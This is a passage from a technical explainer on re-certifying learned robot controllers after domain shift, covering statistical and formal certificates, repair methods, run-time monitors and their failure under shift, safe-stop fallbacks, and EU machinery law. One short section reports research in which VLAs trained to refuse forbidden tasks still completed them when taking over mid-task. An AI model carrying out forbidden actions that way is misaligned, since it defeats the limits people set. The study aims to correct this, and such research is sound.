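where ρ is the share of the certified volume that may be wrong (0.5%), V is the certified volume, and d measures how heavily the robot concentrates on particular inputs. The certificate fixes ρ and V, but d depends on where the large network steers the robot. If a new warehouse route keeps the robot near one of the wrongly certified spots, it could break a rule in far more than 0.5% of steps. A new route may also take it outside the certified volume more often, where the filter can interrupt its work.

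Corsi and colleagues say that the module needs no new verification on hardware as long as the processed sensor readings stay within the verified range and use the same scaling. The proof about the module then remains valid, but a reading can be in range and still wrong. When a LiDAR ray returns nothing, their software records the maximum distance of 3 m, so a surface that deflects the beam, like those that caused crashes in the racing car tests, would look like open space.

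The certificate can't show that the rules suit the new site. The simulated Stretch moves about 6 cm per step, so a threshold of 0.2 m leaves it roughly three steps before it reaches an obstacle. A faster robot might need a larger threshold. The rules apply only when several neighbouring rays return short distances at once, and the rays are 18° apart, so a chair leg straight ahead could block a single ray without triggering any rule. Corsi and colleagues name as a limit of their approach that rules about LiDAR distances can't express requirements such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

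### Repairing only the states that fail

When a new proof fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this may change its behaviour everywhere and create new faults. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which uses the failed proof to find a small repair. It works on controllers that round their inputs, which divides the state space into a finite number of cells with one fixed command in each. The rounding also makes the proof easier, because the program can use the exact command for each cell instead of bounding a network's output.

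ReachECO repeats these steps:

1. Compute the reachable states one time step at a time, until some of them lead to an unsafe state.
2. Search for another command that would keep those states safe.
3. If there is none, go back one time step and search for a command that allows a safe path from there. Keep going back until one exists.
4. Choose commands that satisfy all the repairs found so far, changing the original controller as little as possible. This can be difficult because two repairs may need different commands in the same cell.
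5. Resume the proof from the earliest step that the repair affects.

When a robot has momentum, the repair must go back to earlier commands. On the wet floor, a braking robot that is 0.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.6 m/s will crash whatever it does, so the repair has to change the command while the robot is still more than a metre away.

The finished repair is a table of corrections that the controller adds to its output in the listed cells. Its commands stay the same everywhere else. ReachECO returns a repaired controller only if that controller has passed the proof. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

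| Simulated task | State variables | Controllers repaired or certified | Amount changed | Time per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 | 12.6% of states on average | 19 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15–65 min |
| Car among obstacles | 4 | 1 | 39 of 40,000 cells | 42 s |

Before repair, the cruise controllers collided in 12–33% of sampled runs. After repair, they were proven safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with repeated retraining on the failures, giving both methods a list of the states from which a crash is unavoidable. ReachECO changed the command in 8.2% of states, while retraining the same kind of controller changed it in 96.9%.

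The car had completed 1,000 sampled runs without touching an obstacle, yet its proof failed at the third time step. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, a search for failures that proves nothing if it finds none. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed. A rare crash may be possible in these cells, or the proof may have overestimated where the car could go. Either way, the certificate required changing only 39 cells.

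All three tasks are simulations with at most four state variables, far fewer than a walking robot has. Each certificate also relies on the dynamics Kresse and colleagues wrote down. Their cruise control model allows braking at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can achieve. A real car would need a new model and a new run of ReachECO, as would any repaired controller moved to a different floor. Sometimes no repair will exist, because the robot can start in a state where a crash is already unavoidable. Engineers then have to lower the robot's speed or keep it off that floor.

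## Repeating the tests and watching for the next shift

Many robots are too complicated for engineers to prove that they will follow their safety rules, and for some controllers the attempted proof fails. Engineers can still run the adapted controller many times in the target domain, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit applies only while conditions stay as they were in the trials, so the robot also needs a monitor that raises an alarm when conditions change, and a safe way to respond.

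### How many trials are enough

If a controller fails in a share ε of its runs, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is

(1−ε)ᴺ

A controller that fails at least 1% of the time (ε = 1%) has less than a 5% chance of completing N = 299 runs without a failure. Engineers who see 299 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 successes in a row. At five minutes per run, testing takes about 25 hours for the 1% limit and 250 hours for the 0.1% limit.

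A failure during the trials doesn't rule out a certificate. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the general rule. After k failures in N runs, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1−β if

Σ C(N,i)·εⁱ·(1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly ε. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, engineers need 473 runs if one of them fails and 628 if two fail. They have to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good gives a bad controller extra chances to pass.

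The rule works equally well for a cart-pole and a VLA. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) points out that such limits depend only on the results, the number of runs and the chosen confidence, not on the robot's complexity. The runs can be simulated or physical, but they must be independent of each other and follow the same probabilities as the robot's real work. Sending a robot down one aisle 299 times in an afternoon tests it on only one floor in one kind of light.

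### Why repeated tuning spoils the bound

Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a controller, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and give each version 299 new trials. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the engineers install that version and report only its 299 successes, their claim of 95% confidence is wrong.

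Vincent and colleagues show that choosing the best of several controllers requires a correction. They demonstrate this on a simulated 20-joint hand that handles an egg of uncertain mass and friction. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error among the controllers. With 20 controllers, each gets 0.25% instead of 5% and needs 597 successes instead of 299.

If engineers adjust a controller until it succeeds in the 299 situations where they first tested it, the final score mainly shows that it fits those situations. To find out how well it works in others, they need new trials that had no influence on the tuning.

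### What an old certificate is still worth

Engineers can't add runs from the source domain, such as the braking robot's runs on a dry floor, to the count for the target domain, because outcomes in the two domains have different probabilities. The source runs are useful only if engineers know how different the domains are.

Let P(A) be the probability that a run in the source domain belongs to some set A of possible runs, such as all runs in which the robot turns left. Let Q(A) be the same probability in the target domain. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference for any set:

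d = max |Q(A) − P(A)|

The runs that end in failure, F, are one of these sets, so their probability can't differ by more than d. It follows that

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d

If the old failure rate is at most 1% and the distance is 0.05, we can therefore conclude only that the new failure rate is at most 6%. The real rate can come close to that limit. If the new building is identical except that 5% of runs cross a wet patch, and the robot crashes on every one of those, its failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%.

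More testing in the source domain would hardly help, since even a perfect record there leaves a 5% limit on the failure rate. In the target domain, 49 runs without a failure are enough to support a 6% limit at 95% confidence, and engineers don't need to know d.

The distance is also hard to measure. It compares whole runs, so small differences at each step add up. If each step's outcome differs by a distance of 0.001, the distance for a 200-step run can reach 0.18. Differences that don't affect safety also increase the distance. A robot with very little random variation that weighs one gram more than its simulated copy may follow a slightly different path from the copy on every run, which gives a distance close to 1 even if the robot is just as safe.

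Engineers can show that the distance is large by finding one set of runs whose probability differs greatly between the two environments. To show that it is small, they would have to rule out a large difference for every set. If they compared only how often runs fail, they would have to measure the new failure rate, which is the quantity they wanted to bound.

With some methods, engineers therefore have to assume a limit on how far the real distribution is from the simulated one. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses simulated runs to calculate a region that contains the robot's whole path with a stated probability. The result holds for every real distribution within the chosen distance. For a total variation distance of 0.03, the region has to contain 98% of simulated runs to guarantee that it contains 95% of real ones.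 That guarantee may not hold if the real distance is greater than 0.03, so engineers need evidence for that limit.

### Alternating training with statistical checks

When a controller fails its trials, the failures show where it needs more training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine the two in a loop:

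1. Use a simplified linear model to calculate a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe.
2. Train a neural network on a set of simulated starts and disturbances from that region.
3. Test the network on new random starts and disturbances. If any run breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward, add it to the training set, retrain, and restart the test from scratch.
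4. When the network passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat steps 2 and 3. If no network passes there, return to the last one that did and try another direction.

A pass means that the failure rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence, which takes 459 successful runs by the formula above. Restarting the test for each new network keeps old results from counting toward it. However, each test has its own chance of passing a bad network, so over many rounds the chance that at least one bad network passes can exceed 1%.

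The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a drone with 12 state variables. If both figures are volumes, each region grew by the same average of about 57% in each direction. The comparison is also uneven because the certified regions are for a simple controller that is safe from every start in its region if the linear model is right, while the final regions are for a trained network that may fail from 1% of starts.

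Four networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed the same test. They had reached similar rewards in training but broke safety limits in 3–14% of cart-pole runs and 5–48% of drone runs, even in the smaller regions.

Curcio and colleagues then tested their networks on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. With the fan off, a network trained with noise added to its observations and actions brought the cart-pole to rest in 58–85 control steps, while the mathematically certified controller took at least 953. With the fan on, the certified controller failed on the drone, and the noise-trained network flew the course with the smallest average tracking error.

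But passing the test in simulation was not enough for transfer. The first-stage networks had also passed, for the smaller region, yet the cart-pole network trained without noise could not balance the pole, and neither drone network completed its course in a more realistic simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. The final networks had also trained for longer, though, so longer training may also have helped. The guarantee covers only the simulated starts and disturbances, and the team leaves a closer link to real-world guarantees for future work.

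### Certifying a filter in the conditions it creates

A safety filter can cause a domain shift by itself, because each intervention sends the robot somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) studied this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, using a simulated task where a car overtakes another while a third approaches. Their filter uses a network that scores how safe the car would be if a backup controller took over. The backup takes over when the score falls to a margin or below.

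The margin was set using 10,000 states from runs without a margin. Adding it makes the backup take over earlier, in states where it has had less training, so a more cautious filter can be less safe. Of the five filters tested, the one with the largest margin had the most violations, at 22%, compared with 2% for the best filter and 46% for the car with no filter.

Tabbara and colleagues deal with this by testing again after fixing the margin. They run the final filter from N random starts and count the k runs with a violation. Their estimate of the probability that a run is safe follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, which gives the same limits as the sampling rule above. A combination of all five filters had violations in two of 50 runs (4%), so its true violation rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The combination didn't beat the best single filter, but it avoided most of the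 harm from the worst one. These runs were simulated, so a real car would need its own test runs.

Hu limits the certificate to conditions in which the robot's estimates are likely to be right. In his simulated example, a car has to infer whether a person crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway. An ordinary sampling test counts every crash against the filter, including those caused by a wrong guess, so the filter has to be more cautious everywhere. Certifying and using the filter only where the guess is expected to be reliable gave a much larger certified set of states. Engineers still have to decide what the car does in other conditions.

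### What each kind of certificate promises

| | Statistical certificate | Mathematical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | A random start is probably safe | Every start in the region is safe |
| Failures | Up to a stated rate | None, if the model is right |
| Chance that the result is wrong | A stated value, such as 5% | None, if the model and proof are right |
| Length of run | As long as the trials | Can be unlimited |
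| What it requires | Independent runs from the right conditions | Equations for the dynamics and a controller simple enough to analyse |

A robot can meet a statistical certificate and still fail every time in a small region. The drone's original certified region is only about 0.45% of the enlarged one by volume, so a network that crashed from every start in the original region could still meet a 1% failure limit for the enlarged one. Curcio and colleagues also report no violations in the original region, so this didn't happen to their drone. But a robot that always leaves from the same charging dock needs trials from that dock.

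A mathematical certificate has no such gaps, but the model it relies on may leave something out, such as the reflective surfaces that made the LiDAR racing car crash. Physical trials include such effects even if nobody thought of them, as long as they occur where and when the trials are run.

### How a monitor sets its alarm threshold

After the robot starts work, floors wear, loads change and people move the furniture. A run-time monitor checks for signs that the trials no longer represent the robot's conditions.

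Some monitors use results from many runs. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) compares the average cost in a new environment with a bound on the expected cost in the training conditions. If each cost lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over n runs exceeds the bound by τ or more without a shift is at most exp(−2nτ²). For a robot with a bound of 10% on its failure rate, the probability of eight or more failures in 20 runs would be at most about 2.7%. This method can avoid flagging a harmless shift such as the extra gram, but it can detect a harmful one only after failures have occurred.

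A monitor that has to prevent failures needs a warning score that it can calculate during a run. Conformal prediction is a way to turn such scores into an alarm threshold:

1. Choose a score that rises when something looks wrong, such as the largest difference so far between commanded and measured speed.
2. Record the highest score in each of n normal runs that played no part in training.
3. Sort these scores and set the threshold at number (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.
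4. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new run is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores.

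It does assume that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. A domain shift breaks this assumption. If the braking robot moves onto thick carpet, its speed may lag behind the command on every run, and the alarm will sound constantly. On smooth wet tiles, its speed may match the command perfectly until it brakes, so the alarm comes too late.

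The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded. For about one set in 20, the true false-alarm rate could be 9% or more. Even when exchangeability holds, a threshold based on normal runs limits only false alarms, so the monitor could still miss many failures.

### When the threshold becomes unreliable

SAFE, a monitor for VLAs, uses a small second network to read the VLA's internal activity at each step and produce a score estimating whether the run will fail. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets the warning threshold, which varies over the course of a run. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to keep this monitor reliable when clutter, lighting, objects or instructions change.

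They create some of these changes before the robot starts work. They add distracting objects to the scene, reword the instruction without changing its meaning, and run the VLA again. The new runs help train the scoring network and set the threshold, while the VLA stays the same.

Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the result by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that set off an alarm. A perfect monitor scores 1. The table gives averages over nine values of α, along with the score of an alarm that sounds on every run:

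| VLA and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | New data for threshold only | New data for scoring only | SAFECAST (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. On the real arm with π0, however, its F1 score was only 0.67 even at the highest sensitivity tested, while an alarm that always sounds scored 0.73. Such an alarm is useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score when most runs fail. Its score here implies that about 58% of the runs failed.

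Changing only the threshold helped much less than retraining the scoring network on the real arm. If successful and failed runs get similar scores in the new conditions, no threshold can separate them. Engineers who see too many false alarms after a move to a new environment should therefore check whether the scores still distinguish successful runs from failed ones before adjusting the threshold.

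The amount of data also matters. For π0 on the real arm, the original calibration set contained only 14 successful runs, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15, or about 7%. Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that the monitor generally did worse when they pooled a wider range of visual and wording changes than when they used only distracting objects and paraphrases. They acknowledge that SAFECAST doesn't restore exchangeability and may fail under changes unlike those it was trained on.

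### What a robot can do after an alarm

An emergency stop can cut the power to an industrial arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid robot needs power to balance, so it would collapse if the power were cut, perhaps onto someone. Engineers instead give it a fallback controller that brings it to a stable standing pose. But as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains, even this fallback can be risky when the robot is surrounded by people, stands on a slippery floor or is holding something.

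Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore estimate whether a stop would work before anyone needs it. For each state x, they define

V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller reaches the standing pose in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation

The robot can stop safely from any state x where V(x) is at least a threshold c. To estimate V, Sun and colleagues take states from the real robot's logs, simulate the fallback controller from each one, and record whether it succeeds. A network trained on these results estimates V while the robot works. Most states are easy to stop from, so they run further simulations mainly from states where the network's errors are largest.

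They used this monitor on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 m tall. When the estimate falls below c, the monitor can warn an operator or begin the stop itself. By then the chance of a safe stop has already begun to fall, so c must be high enough that the stop will probably still succeed.

The estimate applies to one fallback controller in a known task and environment. After fine-tuning, the task controller may take the robot into states the monitor was not trained on, and a slippery floor may make the fallback fail in states that used to be safe. Sun and colleagues vary the physics in their simulations to allow for some of these changes, but engineers who change the robot's site or task need to simulate the stops again and retrain the monitor.

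A robot arm can also fail to stop safely. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs that engineers had modified to refuse certain tasks. Some refused when asked at the start, but completed the task if they took over from the original VLA halfway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

Liu and colleagues replaced the actions in demonstrations of the forbidden tasks with commands to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the VLA on these and on unchanged demonstrations of permitted tasks. In simulation, completion of forbidden tasks after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and drops and similar incidents fell from 12.1% to none. Success on permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99% to 97% in one group of tasks and from 94% to 93% in another. When trained without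 the permitted demonstrations, the VLA could no longer do those tasks.

The method suits only tasks where holding still is safe. It would be the wrong response for a robot with a pan over a flame, for example. Liu and colleagues first checked whether holding still was safe by having a simple program hold the arm still from various points in each task. A monitor could trigger such a program directly, without changing the VLA's weights.

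A fallback that works badly can cancel the benefit of a good monitor. Suppose a robot would fail in 5% of runs without a monitor, and that the monitor catches 90% of these failures in time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. If the fallback succeeds 95% of the time, the overall failure rate drops to about 1%. If a slippery floor reduces the fallback's success rate to 50%, the overall failure rate is about 5.1%, slightly worse than with no monitor. Engineers therefore have to test forced stops in the target domain, both mid-task and from rest.

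## Deciding which checks to repeat before release

Engineers rarely have time to repeat every proof, trial and calibration after a change. Just showing that a robot fails in less than 1% of its runs can take 25 hours. But if engineers repeat only the checks that come to mind, they may overlook one that relied on the old conditions. They can choose more systematically by going through the four parts of the safety claim: controller, dynamics, starting region and requirement.

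### Tracing a change to the checks it affects

Gao and colleagues argue in *Physical AI* that an update can upset a monitor's calibration or a filter's fit with the controller, as well as the controller's own behaviour. They want engineers to identify which estimates, assumptions about dynamics and conditions for intervention each update affects, and then decide which checks to repeat. With the four-part claim, this becomes a procedure:

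1. For every certificate, write down the controller version, dynamics, starting region and requirement that it assumed, with numbers. For the braking robot, these might be a top speed of 2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, friction of at least 0.51, obstacles that appear at least 0.6 m ahead, and no contact.
2. Record what has changed, and measure it where possible.
3. Mark every certificate that assumed something else, along with every result derived from it.
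4. Repeat the marked checks, starting with those that others depend on. Engineers should measure the floor before they correct the filter, and correct the filter before they set an alarm threshold, because the filter affects what a normal run looks like.
5. Test the controller, filter, monitor and fallback together in the target domain.

The procedure can miss an assumption that nobody wrote down. The braking robot's stopping-distance formula leaves out mass because it assumes that tyre grip limits the braking force, and a new payload can make that assumption false. Suppose the robot weighs 50 kg and its brakes can supply 350 N. On the good floor the tyres slip at 294 N, so the assumption holds. With a 30 kg load, the tyres could transmit 471 N, but the brakes still supply only 350 N. The robot now needs 0.66 m to stop and hits an obstacle 0.6 m away at about 0.7 m/s. Engineers should therefore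 check what each formula assumes, as well as which numbers appear in it.

### Five common changes

The table shows which checks each change requires when everything else stays the same.

| Change | Distilled rule | Safety filter | Proof | Alarm threshold and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New floor | Measure fidelity on states from the new floor; repeat any proof about the rule | Measure friction; correct the model and the barrier function | Keep the output bounds; recompute the reachable states | Record new normal runs; test forced stops on the new floor |
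| New payload | As for a new floor, with the new mass | Correct mass and balance; check brake and motor limits | Keep the output bounds; recompute the reachable states | Record new normal runs; test forced stops with the load |
| New camera | Measure fidelity using the new images | Measure errors and delay in the distances it supplies | Check that inputs stay in the verified range; recompute the reachable states | Check that scores still separate good runs from bad; retest any fallback that uses the camera |
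| Fine-tuned weights | Distil the new network | Keep the model; count steps with no allowed command | Repeat the output bounds and reachable states | Retrain scores that use the network's internal activity; test stops from the states it now reaches |
| New task | Check that the rule suits the task; measure fidelity on its states | Add any new requirement | Prove the new requirement from the new starting region | Redefine failure; check that stopping halfway is safe |

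Every row also requires new trials of the whole system. There is less work for some designs, such as a FEARL robot whose safety module stays frozen.

A move to another building can bring several of these changes at once, so engineers have to combine the rows for those changes. They should also look for indirect changes. For example, fine-tuning changes the controller, but if it makes the robot faster, the robot may also start using a ramp it never used before and meet new situations there.

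### Why the parts need a joint test

Gao and colleagues recommend testing the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback under the changed conditions before release. Testing each part separately can miss failures caused by the timing between them.

Suppose the braking robot drives at 2 m/s on the wet floor, where it needs 1.22 m to stop. Its filter brakes 1.22 m from an obstacle, its fallback can stop it in the same distance, and its monitor detects a frozen range sensor within 0.3 s. Each part passes its own test. Then the sensor freezes 1.3 m from an obstacle. The filter keeps using the old reading and lets the robot drive on. By the time the monitor raises the alarm, the robot is 0.7 m from the obstacle. The fallback brakes as designed, but the robot hits the obstacle at 1.43 m/s.

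In this case the filter and the controller fail together because they share a sensor. Engineers could start braking at 1.82 m to allow for the monitor's delay, or detect the fault sooner by checking the time stamp on each reading, which Gao and colleagues describe as inexpensive. Engineers would find the problem only by injecting faults into the complete system, because normal driving would probably not reveal it.

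The release should consist of one recorded combination of weights, calibration, filter settings and hardware. Engineers can keep the previous combination in case the new one fails, but Gao and colleagues warn that restoring old software may not restore the old behaviour if the robot has physically changed since.

### What European machinery law requires

Engineers may repeat checks on their own judgment, but in the European Union the law can also require it. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements that machines must meet before they are sold or first used. It covers most robots that work in factories and warehouses, but excludes means of transport by air and machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories.

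The regulation does not apply until 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must use the older Machinery Directive through 19 January and only the regulation after that, with no transitional period. Older summaries often give 14 January, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed that date to 20 January.

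A change to a machine already in use triggers a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The regulation defines this as a physical or digital change that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The risk makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

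Anyone who makes such a change, except a private individual modifying a machine for their own use, takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine and declare that it complies. According to the preamble, if the change is to an assembly of machines, whoever makes it should not have to repeat tests on the machines it does not affect.

New weights can meet this definition, which covers digital changes. If a warehouse company fine-tunes the braking robot to drive at 2.5 m/s and then has to connect another laser scanner to the safety controls, it has probably made a substantial modification. But if lowering a speed limit in the software is enough to remove the added risk, the third condition may not be met, even though the old proof no longer holds for the new controller.

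A wet floor doesn't meet the definition of a substantial modification, because nobody has modified the machine. But a company can't conclude from this that its old checks still hold. Individual countries may also set their own rules to protect people who work with machines. The definition doesn't specify how much a learned controller's behaviour may change before somebody has to test it again.

The regulation addresses machine learning more directly in safety functions, which are meant to reduce a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An adaptive filter that keeps retraining its model while it protects people would probably qualify. A learned controller that only folds towels, with a fixed filter to keep people safe, would not. The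 wording does not make clear whether a filter counts as self-evolving if engineers retrain it every few months and freeze it in between.

*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association CEMA, describes further duties for manufacturers of self-evolving machines. Manufacturers must consider how such a machine will behave after sale, including where it will move and which tasks it will perform. The machine must also store data each time safety software makes a decision. These records would help engineers work out which version of an adapting system was in control when something went wrong.

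### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after any substantial modification (Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have examined these changes. If the system's intended purpose changes, it counts as a new system and needs its own assessment.

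This would let a manufacturer get approval for a range of behaviour, but the article does not explain how to show that every future version in the range is safe. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of businesses calls the definition of substantial modification vague, though it is mainly concerned with general-purpose models.

The rule no longer applies directly to machinery. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended both laws, took effect on 27 July 2026. The omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 43 isn't one of them.

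The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 43 is missing from this list too, so the Commission may still write something similar but doesn't have to.

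Robot makers therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The AI Act has a similar exemption, but makes prior assessment and documentation a condition of it. Under the Machinery Regulation's definition, the manufacturer only needs to have foreseen or planned the change, although the preamble says that the risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A manufacturer that merely announces "regular AI updates" might try to claim the exemption, but it would have no evidence that the updates are safe.

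### Standards for industrial robots

Standards turn general legal duties into measurable limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots in 2025. Gao and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the robots and ISO 10218-2:2025 covers their applications, while an older specification, ISO/TS 15066:2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. One method in the older specification is to keep a protective distance between person and robot. This distance has to allow for the movement of both, reaction and stopping times, and measurement uncertainty.

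Suppose a person walks towards the braking robot at 1.6 m/s and keeps walking until the robot has stopped. Without any allowance for measurement error, the distance is

S = 1.6·(t + v/(μg)) + v·t + v²/(2μg)

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, and the other two add up to the robot's stopping distance.

| Condition | Robot's stopping distance | Protective distance |
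|---|---|---|
| Original robot, good floor | 0.54 m | 1.24 m |
| Fine-tuned robot at 2.5 m/s, good floor | 0.78 m | 1.62 m |
| Original robot, wet floor | 1.22 m | 3.01 m |

Engineers have to recalculate the protective distance whenever they change the controller's top speed or a shift in dynamics lengthens the stopping time. The distance set for the original robot is too short if the robot now moves faster or takes longer to stop.

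Gao and colleagues stress that engineers must assess conformity for the integrated system under its operating conditions, and that evidence about a learned controller or a filter covers only a component. A manufacturer's certificate for an arm would not show whether the arm is safe with a new gripper, a fine-tuned VLA and people walking past. Gao and colleagues mention no clause in ISO 10218 about controllers that keep learning.

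### Humanoids before their standard exists

Humanoids can fall if an emergency stop cuts their power, and Mint reports that some weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). The makers say they know of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, although one recently kicked a small child during a performance in China.

An ISO panel is studying what happens when these robots lose stability, and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Existing rules cover part of the problem. The Machinery Regulation requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. Gao and colleagues also describe IEC 60204-1, a standard that generally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off. It allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors that it is standing still. A humanoid that has to balance may need such an exception, and engineers would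 then have to test its balancing controller as part of the emergency stop.

Meanwhile, the makers have chosen different solutions. Agility's robots work inside a transparent plastic cage at a car-parts factory, which keeps people away even if the controller fails. The following are the companies' own claims, for which Mint gives no test results:

- Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.
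- Dexmate puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, and says they will not fall.
- Nvidia says that its new safety system uses sensor data to stop a humanoid when conditions are unsafe and to let it continue when they are safe.
- Fort Robotics says that its controllers and software combine information from several sources, including where a person is and in what pose.
- Cobot says that its wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack the grip strength to do serious damage.

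A cage, a low centre of mass or a weak motor still limits harm after fine-tuning if the hardware stays the same. A system that has to recognize people or choose when to stop needs new tests when the site, sensors or behaviour changes. Mechanical measures also have limits, since a tall load can raise a wheeled robot's centre of mass.

### Freezing a controller or letting it adapt

Whoever gets a robot approved has good reason to freeze its controller, because the proofs, distilled rules and test results all refer to one set of weights. Freezing it also lets accident investigators run exactly the same network again. If the robot learns every day, engineers can't complete the 25 hours of trials for one version before the next replaces it.

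But freezing the controller doesn't stop the environment from changing, and the safety claim depends on both. Suppose the braking robot's floor wears smooth over a year and friction falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The frozen robot still drives at 2 m/s and brakes 0.6 m from an obstacle, but it now needs 0.65 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. A robot that noticed the change and slowed to 1.9 m/s would stop in time. Adaptation also helped a four-legged robot carry heavy loads in tests by Li and colleagues.

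Adaptation can make a robot less safe, as it did with the KUKA arm that trained on reward alone. Freezing the weights doesn't rule this out, because a robot can still change its behaviour by updating an estimate.

Freezing the controller is the better default when a robot can stop safely and a monitor can measure the conditions that matter. If friction falls below 0.51, the braking robot can stop work until engineers approve a lower speed. The case for freezing is weaker when a robot can't stop safely, such as a drone in changing wind. The drone has to respond to the wind immediately, so its engineers need evidence that covers that response.

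### Approving a range of behaviour

Engineers can avoid the choice between a fixed controller and unrestricted learning by approving a range of settings before release. For the braking robot, they could allow any top speed v between 1 and 2 m/s that satisfies

v·t + v²/(2μg) ≤ 0.6 m

where μ is a cautious estimate of friction. At 1 m/s the robot can stop with friction as low as 0.10, compared with 0.51 at 2 m/s. Within this range, the robot can slow down on a worn floor without a new proof each time.

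The approval holds only if the proof covers every permitted setting and a separate mechanism enforces the limits, as clipping does in SafeAdapt. The friction estimate also needs a margin for error and delay. If the robot learns this estimate during operation, estimating friction becomes a safety function, so engineers can't treat it as an ordinary part of the controller.

A simpler arrangement would let the robot lower its top speed by itself but require a person to approve any increase. A wrong estimate could then make the robot slower than necessary, but never faster than the approved 2 m/s. This works because a lower speed shortens the braking robot's stopping distance on every floor. The same rule would be a poor one for a walking robot that needs a quick step to keep its balance.

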